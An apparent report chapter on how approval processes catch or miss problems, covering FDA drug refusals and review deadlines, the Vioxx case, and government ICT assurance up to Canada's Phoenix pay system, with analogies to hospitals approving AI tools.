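Of 1,000 programmes, 927 stop before they reach the regulator, which turns down about 6 of the other 73. Companies stop many of the 927 themselves, and Chancellor names poor sales prospects as a leading cause, so low pass rates in trials do not measure how many dangerous drugs the process caught. More than 75% of programmes passed Phase I in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% did in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop weak ones sooner.

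Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, think that success rates built up phase by phase are biased, so they compare the number of drugs that large companies put into Phase I with the number the FDA approved. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry did not change in 2025, and that development took as long as at any time in the past decade.

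### What the FDA refuses

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) reviews FDA files on 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them, half, at the first attempt. It approved another 71 after companies resubmitted them, with a median delay of 435 days. By June 2013 it had not approved the remaining 80.

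Of the 151 first refusals, 48 rested on doubts about whether the drug worked, 39 on doubts about its safety, and 41 on both. The FDA refused the other 23 drugs over faults in manufacturing or labelling, although the evidence of their safety and efficacy was satisfactory.

Some of these refusals probably saved lives. In trials of 11 drugs, patients on the new drug died at a higher rate than patients on the comparison treatment, although chance may explain some of the differences. The FDA approved none of the 11 during the study period. Another 20 drugs beat a placebo but looked too weak compared with existing treatments.

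In other cases the FDA could not tell whether the drug was good. It was unsure of the right dose for 24 drugs. For 20, the trials had measured the wrong thing, such as a change in a laboratory reading that might not help anyone feel better or live longer. It is unclear whether refusing these drugs was right. The researchers worked for the FDA and agreed among themselves on the reasons for each refusal, so their study describes the agency's reasons but does not test whether it was right to refuse.

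The counts support having specialists who look for different faults. In 2012, Andrew von Eschenbach, a former head of the FDA, proposed that the agency approve some drugs on evidence of safety and leave tests of effectiveness until after sale (Gaffney 2012, *Former FDA Commissioner*). If that rule had covered all 48 drugs refused over efficacy alone, and nothing else had stood in their way, patients would have received the 15 that the FDA later approved sooner. They would also have received 33 drugs that the FDA had still not found convincing by the end of the study.

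The reviewers' objections also overlapped less than it appears from the 41 drugs refused on both safety and efficacy grounds. Sacks and colleagues counted every doubt about dose under both, which automatically puts 24 drugs in both groups.

### The published refusal letters

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter that describes the specific deficiencies and may recommend how to fix them (FDA, *Complete Response Letters*). The agency now has a public database of these letters, but until 2025 outsiders mostly had to rely on what companies announced. In 2015, FDA researchers found that these announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy.

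In July 2025, the FDA published about 200 complete response letters. Of 202 letters, 150 (74%) involved quality or manufacturing problems, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025). But every letter in this batch concerned a product that the FDA later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September, the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, the first of their kind to become public, according to Wicks and Butler's *Radical Transparency, Act II* (2025).

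The consultancy RSM has since reviewed more than 300 FDA rejection letters. Among the 219 products that later won approval, its *Insights from FDA complete response letters* lists manufacturing and product quality as the most common problem, accounting for 90 rejections (41%).

Sacks and colleagues blamed manufacturing for only 19 of the 151 refusals they studied, or 13%. The gap is mainly because they counted a manufacturing fault only when the evidence on safety and efficacy was already satisfactory, whereas the 74% includes any letter that listed one.

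A collection of letters about approved drugs overrepresents the faults that companies can fix and underrepresents those that prevent approval. In the 2014 study, 76% of the drugs that never won approval had efficacy problems, compared with 39% of those that eventually did.

European records, which include refused and withdrawn applications, show the same pattern. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, which covers 2021 to 2025, found clinical concerns behind every refusal. Other objections appeared only alongside them. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* examines 330 applications that companies withdrew between 2006 and 2024. Doubts about efficacy made up a third of the 1,040 objections and comments it counted.

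### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

In the 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). Review slowed as the agency added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and by 1991 it took 33 months on average. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. For most others it was twelve months, reduced to ten from 1997. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

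A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined the FDA's drug review deadlines. Of the drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new black-box warning, the strongest warning the FDA puts on a label.

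The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the result noticeably.

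Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They first showed that the deadlines had changed the timing of FDA decisions. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines, approvals had not bunched in this way.

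Among 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the rest. These estimates adjust for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the number of similar drugs, and whether the drug had priority. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its standard error is compatible with odds from about 1.5 to about 32 times as high.

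Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee, and in a 2003 government survey, FDA staff described a rush to finish labels. If they are right, the deadlines did more to weaken drug warnings than to let bad drugs through. A hospital that hurried its clinical safety officer could similarly approve the right tool without telling staff about its known errors.

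Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, on the FDA's side, argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new analysis omits obvious confounding variables and contains clear data errors. When they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli is the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so each side was defending an earlier position.

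A separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, found the link again in later data. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had safety events at 0.46 times the rate of the others.

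Fast review was therefore not dangerous in itself. A drug with clear evidence may pass quickly, while reviewers may argue over a doubtful one until the deadline. The doubtful drug would then have more safety problems later even if the FDA had spent another six months reviewing it. Reviewers may also have cut corners as the deadline approached. Comparing approved drugs cannot separate these explanations well, because the evidence on each drug affects when the FDA approves it. Randomly assigning different deadlines to similar applications would separate them, but none of these studies could do that.

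### Warnings, withdrawals and harm

All these studies measure safety by the later actions of regulators and companies, which are only loosely related to how many patients were harmed. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* breaks down the 123 events in Downing's study into 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. About 32% of the products had at least one event, and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval.

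A new warning can mean that the review missed something it should have caught, or that monitoring worked and found a side effect too rare to appear in trials before millions of people took the drug. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 through an early-approval route that accepts less complete evidence of benefit. Of these, 36 had a later safety action, mostly a new warning on the label, but only 2 left the market for safety reasons. An effective cancer drug with an extra warning may still be a good drug for a patient with few other options.

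Withdrawals are a more concrete measure of safety, and they are rare. Of the approved drugs in the study by Sacks and colleagues, only one, the painkiller valdecoxib, left the market over safety. That is a good record, but it is not due to review alone, since companies had already dropped most of the weak drugs during trials. It also doesn't measure how much harm the refused drugs would have done.

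Giving the FDA more power over drugs it has already approved has not had an obvious effect either. A 2007 law let the agency order companies to run further studies and change labels. A review of 560 drugs, described in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, found no overall change in the time to a drug's first safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier.

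### What refusal and delay cost

Nobody files a report when a patient dies waiting for a drug, so economists have to estimate this harm indirectly. The best-known attempt is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). After thalidomide, a 1962 law required American companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman used the pre-1962 relationship between the drug market and new launches to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. Actual launches fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, far below his prediction. He found little sign that the law had reduced the share of useless drugs, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

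Peltzman blamed the law for the whole shortfall, which is the weak point of his estimate. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law. Launches also fell in Britain, which did not yet require the same proof that drugs worked.

The 1992 deadlines made review faster, so they test the question from the opposite direction. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the new system saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that companies submitted under the system and later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, faster review was clearly worthwhile. But the estimate of harm covers only withdrawn drugs, and in Downing's study, warnings and safety communications outnumbered withdrawals by 40 to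 1. If hurried reviews mainly produced poor labels, the estimate would leave out much of the harm.

The best level of strictness also depends on the disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do the least total harm, counting both useless drugs approved and useful drugs refused. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, the best threshold was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

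Refusals also delay drugs and add to companies' costs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, estimates that the development and approval process costs over $1.1 billion, and argues that such costs mean fewer new drugs in future. According to RSM, the median time from a refusal letter to approval is 1.5 years, and more than 21 months when manufacturing was the main problem.

Applicants cause some of this delay themselves. The FDA occasionally declines to begin a review because an application is too incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that such applications, once resubmitted, took about 16 to 18 months longer to win approval than the average for all applications in 2018. In 26% of these cases, the company had ignored the agency's earlier advice.

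### How far the comparison with AI goes

Unlike a hospital's approval chain, the FDA weighs its specialists' findings together and makes a single decision, even when they disagree. It can therefore accept more risk when the benefit is large. Among the 2000–2012 applications, it approved 68% of priority drugs at the first attempt, compared with 40% of the rest. When each reviewer has a veto, nobody can make that trade-off between risk and benefit. The drug record is good evidence for having specialists look for different faults, but much weaker evidence for letting each of them stop a proposal alone. Even a single agency can fail to combine what its specialists know, as later happened with the painkiller rofecoxib.

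Nearly half of the drugs the FDA refused at first eventually reached patients, usually because the company answered the objections in the FDA's letter. The earlier examples of approval chains treated every refusal as final, so they overstate the number of sound tools lost wherever a supplier can fix a fault and reapply. Hospitals would gain the same benefit only if they explained their refusals as precisely as the FDA does.

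Regulators found new safety problems with about a third of the products in Downing's study, even though a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval. AI tools keep changing, so four years, the typical time to a drug's first safety event, would be far too long to wait before checking a letter-drafting tool again. But a hospital can run an updated version on recorded consultations and find wrong diagnoses in the letters the same day, whereas a drug's effect on the heart may take years to appear.

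Drug trials also have outcomes that most doctors accept, such as survival or pain, though the FDA refused 20 of the 151 drugs partly because their trials had measured the wrong outcome. Most AI tools have no agreed outcome. A supplier might report that its program transcribes 98% of words correctly, but leaving the word "not" out of a letter can make a GP think a patient is allergic to penicillin when they aren't. The hospital would have to choose its own measure, perhaps dangerous errors per thousand letters, and compare the program's rate with the rate in letters that consultants write themselves. The FDA clears some AI software as medical devices, but through other routes that often require less evidence than a new drug needs.

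The strictness of review should vary between AI tools, as it does between drugs for different cancers. If a hospital refuses a letter-drafting program, consultants may spend some evenings writing letters, but if it refuses a program that reliably spots sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, patients could die. A hospital that applies the same approval steps and standards to both is likely to be too lenient with one or too strict with the other.

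Researchers could study the FDA's decisions because one agency had kept the files on 302 applications, including the reasons for every refusal. Hundreds of hospitals review the same few AI products separately, and they seldom publish what they refused or why. Before anyone could repeat the study by Sacks and colleagues for AI, hospitals would have to pool their records of refusals and track which tools later passed.

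## When a drug's risks fell between two offices

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. Two FDA offices shared responsibility for its safety, one approving new drugs and the other watching for harm once they were on sale. Critics blamed this split for the delay in withdrawing Vioxx. The case is a good test of the claim that risks build up where no team is assigned to look, because lawsuits and congressional hearings made public much of what the company and the agency knew.

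### Five years on the market

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause fatal stomach bleeding. Vioxx seemed to cause less, so the FDA gave it a six-month priority review. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), results from about 5,000 patients who took the drug before approval showed no extra heart attacks or strokes. But David Graham, a safety researcher at the agency, told senators that one early Merck trial had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack, even at a low dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

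The clear signal came from a later Merck trial, VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems but about five times as many heart attacks. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the published article gave the stomach results as Vioxx's risk relative to naproxen's, but the heart attack result as naproxen's risk relative to Vioxx's, which came to 0.2. Few readers would have seen at once that this meant a fivefold increase with Vioxx.

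Merck submitted the trial data to the FDA on 29 June 2000, so the agency did not have to rely on the article. Li reviewed the data for the FDA between June and December, in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protects the heart, much as aspirin does. On 1 February 2001 Shari Targum, in the FDA's heart and kidney division, wrote to the anti-inflammatory division, which was handling the application. She noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's theory, and that naproxen would be the preferred drug for heart safety. A committee of outside advisers discussed the trial that month and asked for more evidence.

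The safety office also examined the question in 2001, using reports of heart problems among people taking Vioxx. It concluded that the reports could not show whether the drug was the cause, because older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway. This account comes from *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

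In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about advertising that played down the heart findings, according to Fox News' *Key events involving the safety of Vioxx and other painkillers*. The drug's label did not change until 11 April 2002 (Grassley, 2004, *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*), more than 21 months after Merck submitted the data. The new label described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the highest dose, but the FDA did not put this in the "Warnings" section. Graham says the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed that dose.

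Meanwhile Graham was studying patient records with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health care organisation. In August 2004 he prepared to present results showing that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack. Merck was also testing whether Vioxx prevented polyps in the colon. It stopped that trial when patients on the drug had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo, a difference that appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck then withdrew Vioxx, though the FDA had not asked it to.

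### Which office could act

The table uses GAO's figures for 2005 and the names the two offices had then.

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Decide on approval, and on any action after approval | Analyse harm from drugs on sale and advise New Drugs |
| Evidence it mostly used | Clinical trials | Reports of side effects and records of ordinary patients |
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
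| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Power over a drug on sale | Negotiate a new label or restrictions, or propose withdrawal | None of its own |

The staff who knew most about a drug's harms after approval therefore had to persuade the staff who had approved it to act. GAO found no agreed criteria for deciding when a safety problem required action or what action to take. Safety staff described sending their analyses into a "black hole". Their managers kept no record of whether New Drugs had followed the safety office's advice, and could not tell GAO what their office had recommended in 2004. A hospital would create the same split if its review teams could block the purchase of a letter-drafting tool, but the staff who later collected complaints about it could only give advice.

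The Office of New Drugs also had limited power. The FDA could withdraw a drug, but it could not dictate a label. *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*, in the Pink Sheet, reports that adding the heart risk to the Vioxx label took over a year of negotiation. The agency also usually could not order a company to study a suspected danger in a drug already on sale.

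The FDA itself commissioned the other main inquiry from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The resulting report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), asked Congress to strengthen the agency's powers over drugs after approval. Its chapter *A Culture of Safety* (2007) covers the two offices. Reviewers in New Drugs, most of them doctors trained to read randomised trials, often regarded studies of patient records as "soft". Safety staff gave those studies great weight but knew less about trials and about a drug's benefits.

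The committee recommended putting a safety specialist on every new drug's review team and giving the two offices joint authority over safety actions after approval. It opposed a separate safety agency because the people who had spent years studying a drug would then have no part in later decisions about it.

Both inquiries have limits. GAO studied four drugs in detail. It chose them because they had safety problems, and Vioxx was not one of them. The FDA replied that the two offices cooperated in the vast majority of cases. The Institute's committee drew on confidential talks with more than 30 current staff. The head of the drug centre had invited anyone with concerns to come forward, so unhappy staff were probably more likely to take part.

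### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham's report from the Kaiser study estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US. He told senators that this figure was extremely conservative. Using the higher risks from Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and thought 30 to 40% of these were fatal. He also cited the cardiologist Eric Topol's estimate of up to 160,000, which includes strokes.

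*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), the published version of the Kaiser study, shows how uncertain such totals are. It compared patients on Vioxx with patients on celecoxib, a similar drug. At more than 25 milligrams a day, Vioxx multiplied the odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death by 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.1). At lower doses it multiplied them by 1.5 (0.99 to 2.2), so the true effect could have been anything from nothing to a doubling. If celecoxib also harms the heart, the comparison understates the danger of Vioxx. In the study, 27% of cases were fatal. At that rate, Graham's larger range would mean about 24,000 to 38,000 deaths, while his own percentages imply 26,000 to 56,000.

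Kweder, then deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told the same hearing that FDA scientists had questioned the study's design and statistical modelling. Heart attacks have many causes, including smoking and diabetes, and a study based on patient records has to allow for all of them. The totals also leave out the drug's benefits. In VIGOR, patients on Vioxx had fewer than half as many bleeds and other dangerous stomach complications as patients on naproxen, so the net harm was smaller than the heart attack count alone would indicate.

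### Was the split to blame?

By the end of 2001, the FDA's heart specialists, its anti-inflammatory division and its safety office had all considered the heart attacks linked to Vioxx, so the drug was not strictly a gap risk. Any explanation has to account for why the agency knew of the danger for four years and did little more than change the label.

One rival explanation is that the evidence was still too weak. VIGOR had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left patients with rheumatoid arthritis in pain. Its result could therefore mean that Vioxx was harmful, that naproxen was protective, or both. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that there was "very little evidence" for the naproxen theory, but that the agency did not know what had caused the result. A placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no extra heart risk after 14 months.

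Later analysis weakens this defence but does not refute it. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a study that pooled Merck's trials and counted 52 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 12 in the comparison groups. The extra risk did not depend on the length of the trial, which casts doubt on the idea that the danger began only after 18 months. But the estimated increase ranged from almost nothing to nearly threefold, depending on the comparison treatment.

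The evidence was also thin because nobody had both the power and the money to get more. A long safety trial cost an estimated $3 million to $7 million, and the safety office had less than $1 million a year for outside research. Kweder credited the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials" for the discovery that led to withdrawal. The agency did insist that Merck monitor heart problems in its trials, but the trial that led to the withdrawal was designed to study polyps and had begun enrolling patients in 2000, before the advisers met. Merging the two offices would not have given the FDA a trial designed to test whether the drug harmed the heart.

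Berman puts more weight on commercial pressure. Vioxx earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year. In August 2000, two months after the FDA received the VIGOR data, the skater Dorothy Hamill praised the drug in a television talk show appearance that Merck had scripted. Berman argues from internal emails that Merck's scientists knew of the heart risk while the company promoted the drug. This largely explains why Merck resisted a stronger label, but the FDA had the full trial data and could have pressed harder. Berman goes too far in suggesting that a better decision by the journal or the advisers would have kept Vioxx from being approved, since the FDA had approved it for osteoarthritis a year before either saw the VIGOR data.

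Commercial pressure may also have reached the agency through its budget. From 1992 to 2002, the fees that companies paid the FDA could fund faster reviews but not the monitoring of drugs on sale. In a 2003 government survey of 401 FDA reviewers, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their doubts. That pressure may not have come from companies, though. A government panel that investigated similar complaints in 1977 blamed poor management.

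The best evidence that the split itself caused delay comes from a related drug, valdecoxib. In March 2004, safety staff recommended the FDA's strongest warning because they had found serious skin reactions at 8 to 13 times the rate seen with similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs agreed five months later, after asking for one more analysis.

The evidence on Vioxx is more mixed. Graham says that New Drugs pushed him to soften his conclusions in 2004, while Kweder says that he revised them voluntarily after colleagues gave ordinary scientific comments. Graham also says that managers in his own office threatened to stop him presenting the results, and that one called the study "a scientific rumor". An independent safety office under the same managers might not have acted either. The split probably added to the delay in 2004, but the FDA's inability to order a warning or a trial in 2001 seems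 to have mattered more.

Giving the safety office a veto might have taken a useful drug from patients. In 2002 its staff recommended withdrawing the arthritis drug Arava over liver failure. But a panel of senior staff from both offices judged the drug a likely cause in only 2 of 16 cases, and outside advisers voted unanimously that its benefits outweighed its risks. The vote is less convincing because New Drugs had not let the safety staff present their analysis to those advisers.

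### What changed after 2007

A 2007 law gave the FDA most of the power it had lacked over Vioxx by letting it order further studies and label changes. A company that receives a label order has 30 days to propose new wording or object.

The same law required the FDA to build a system for finding harm in medical records, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health care organisations keep their own patient data in a common format, run the FDA's analysis on them and return summary results. This should be much quicker than the Kaiser study, which took nearly three years. But such records often omit smoking and nonprescription aspirin use, the same gaps Graham's critics pointed to, so Sentinel can struggle to tell whether a drug causes common illnesses like heart attacks.

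These powers belong to the agency as a whole, so they did not settle which office should decide. In *The Future of Drug Safety*, its reply to the Institute, the FDA promised management changes to improve communication between review and safety staff. Smith called the reply inadequate in *Sidelining Safety*. The review of 560 drugs found no overall change in the time to a drug's first safety action, so it is also unclear how much the law sped up such actions.

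When the Institute's committee looked at the FDA's process, specialists wrote separate reviews and a clinical reviewer summarised them. In 2019 the FDA began replacing these documents with one integrated review, in which the disciplines work together on each important issue. Had Merck's 2000 application been reviewed this way, Targum and Li would have had to work out together whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

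A joint document can also hide disagreement. Berman could quote Targum's doubts about the naproxen theory because she had put them in her own memo. In an integrated review, the team might have reduced them to a sentence everyone could agree on.

No published evaluation appears to show whether integrated reviews catch more problems than separate ones. A useful evaluation would compare similar drugs reviewed each way and count the safety problems that emerged later. A drug's first safety event typically comes about four years after approval, so the earliest drugs reviewed under the new system have only recently been on sale long enough to include in such a comparison.

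## What public-sector ICT assurance caught and missed

Governments have to judge large information and communication technology (ICT) projects while suppliers are still building them, whereas the FDA judges a finished drug from trial results. Many governments have set up reviews to do this, which officials call assurance. These reviews are closer to AI approval than drug review is, because they concern software that staff must fit into their daily work, but most are only advisory.

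The official reports mainly cover delay and overspending. The clearest evidence of harm comes from inquiries into two failures. In Canada, the managers of a faulty pay system decided for themselves when to launch it. In Australia, several people could have stopped an unlawful debt scheme, but the papers they relied on no longer included the legal warning.

### Who can refuse

In the UK, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) oversees the government's largest projects. It uses a series of five gates, and its Gateway reviews bring in people from outside the project team. Each project also has a green, amber or red rating for how likely it is to meet its objectives on time and within budget. According to NISTA's annual report (2026), a red rating brings a project more expert help but does not stop it.

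The Treasury and investment committees can refuse to approve spending. A department usually needs the Treasury's approval if a project costs more than the department may commit on its own, or if it is novel, contentious or dependent on a new law. Computer Weekly reports that in May 2025 an investment committee declined a contract change for a Home Office police database and chose a contingency plan instead. NISTA was then to review the new plan before the committee met again. As at the FDA, reviewers give their findings to someone who can weigh them against the benefits.

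Australia's Department of Finance runs Gateway reviews on the British model, and the Digital Transformation Agency tracks large digital projects. Its *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* (2026) covers 103 projects at 43 agencies, worth over A$9.7 billion. In Australia too, reviewers advise and ministers decide on funding.

The Netherlands relies more on publicity. The Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, an advisory council, chooses which projects to examine based on their risk, according to its *Jaarrapportage 2025*. In 2025 it issued 20 opinions and one follow-up to an earlier opinion, according to the economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). On 25 June 2025 the council finished an opinion on a software project at the benefits agency UWV. The social affairs ministry sent the opinion to parliament 13 days later and promised a reply (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid,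 2025).

A Dutch agency can accept such advice without changing much. The advisory council advised the electoral council to quantify the work remaining on Abacus, its new software. The electoral council agreed that this deserved attention but said it would remain difficult, according to a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In 2025 the government promised parliament a proposal to improve how departments follow up ICT advice.

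In the US, a security review ends with an official granting or refusing an authority to operate (ATO). United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) traces the requirement to the federal information security law, White House budget office policy and technical standards. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Misunderstood ATOs Are Costing Agencies Time, Money*, a Marine Corps official explains that the approval covers a whole system in its setting, including its users and data. He blames many delays on agencies that think they must authorise each application separately. On his account, a letter-drafting model might need another review when an agency connects it to new patient records, even if the software has not changed.

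| Scheme | What reviewers judge | What a bad review leads to |
|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway review | Likelihood of meeting objectives on time and within budget | More help and closer attention |
| UK spending approval | Whether to spend the money | Possible refusal |
| Australian Gateway review and digital assurance | Likelihood of successful delivery | Advice and support |
| Dutch advisory council | Risks in selected ICT projects | An opinion that the minister sends to parliament |
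| US authority to operate | Remaining security risk | Possible refusal |

The American veto can be slow, as Pahlka's account of agencies imposing all 300 security controls suggests. *Outpaced*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the first half of the military's software approval process takes new commercial suppliers the longest, and that more than a decade of reform has barely changed that half. The report draws on official documents and practitioners' experience, so it is better evidence of where the delay occurs than of its usual length, but it supports the argument that long chains favour experienced suppliers. In MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*, federal officials blamed culture and procedure for the delays.

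An ATO does not establish whether a system is worth having. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) finds that federal IT projects still fail or overrun too often. The ATO requirement does not guarantee good security either. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) finds that four agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, applied three key cloud security practices unevenly.

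### How much the ratings can predict

On 31 March 2026 the UK portfolio contained 189 projects, of which 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, while 17 were exempt from rating. An amber rating means that success looks feasible but significant issues need attention, which is not very informative when 58% of projects have it.

Many ratings also come from the senior official responsible for the project, who supplies one each quarter. NISTA substitutes its own rating only if it has supported or reviewed the project within the past six months. According to Highways Magazine's *NISTA govt major projects rated unachievable*, the official responsible for the Lower Thames Crossing, a road project, rated it green primarily because the government had provided £1.66 billion in extra funding. Extra funding does make delivery more likely, but officials have a reason to be optimistic about projects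 they are responsible for.

During the year 42 projects left the portfolio, and NISTA reports their ratings and outcomes separately.

| Rating on leaving | Projects | Reason for leaving | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 17 | Reported delivery of objectives | 26 |
| Amber | 21 | Closed early | 7 |
| Red | 3 | No longer met the criteria | 8 |
| Exempt | 1 | Replaced by another project | 1 |

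At least three of the seven projects that closed early were rated amber or green, even if the other four were the three red projects and the exempt one. Those ratings were not necessarily wrong, since a minister can cancel a healthy project because priorities have changed. A fair test of the ratings would compare each project's early rating with its final cost, completion date and benefits. NISTA compares one year's ratings with the next, although projects join and leave in between.

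NISTA has also begun using an AI tool, the Early Warning System, to flag projects that may soon be rated red. NISTA reports that the tool has been helpful, but it forecasts ratings, so even perfect forecasts would not show that the ratings identify projects that will fail.

Projects rated medium-high or high confidence made up 74.2% of the budget of Australia's most important tier of digital projects in 2026, up from 39.4% a year earlier, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *How the Australian Government’s digital projects are performing* (2026). Agencies most often explained an improved rating by pointing to milestones they had already reached, so the ratings partly reflect past progress, which may or may not predict what happens after launch. Independent reviewers supplied 80.3% of the ratings in the top two tiers in 2025, and the agencies running the projects supplied most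 of the rest, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key figures* (2026).

The reports have less detail on how long assurance takes. NISTA says it has shortened the wait between a review and a decision but gives no figure. In April 2026 it cut the portfolio to about 80 projects and left departments to manage the others, so it could concentrate on the hardest cases.

### A pay system whose managers approved it themselves

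Canada's federal government pays 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. In 2009 it set out to replace its 40-year-old pay system, and in 2011 its public services department hired IBM to help build a new one, called Phoenix. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reconstructs the project's history from documents, interviews and executives' emails.

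In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the ability to process back pay, and reduced testing instead of asking for more money. In June 2015 they cancelled a pilot planned for one department because the software had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

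Early in 2016 the executives received several warnings. On 27 January an outside firm, S.i. Systems, concluded that Phoenix was ready, but its findings included significant concerns about security and contingency plans. The executives had approved the firm's interview questions and its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. At about the same time as the firm's report, 14 departments and agencies reported significant concerns about training, testing and the new central pay office. On 29 January, officials assured a meeting of more than 30 senior civil servants that they had solved or could work around these problems. The civil servants had only an advisory role and could not formally challenge the launch.

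The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central agency, had hired the consultancy Gartner to study whether departments were ready. On 11 February Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay arrangements and running the old system in parallel. A week later, the executives told their deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready, and did not mention Gartner's findings.

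Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. About 30% of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, and about 51% did a year later. By June 2017, overpayments and underpayments came to more than C$520 million.

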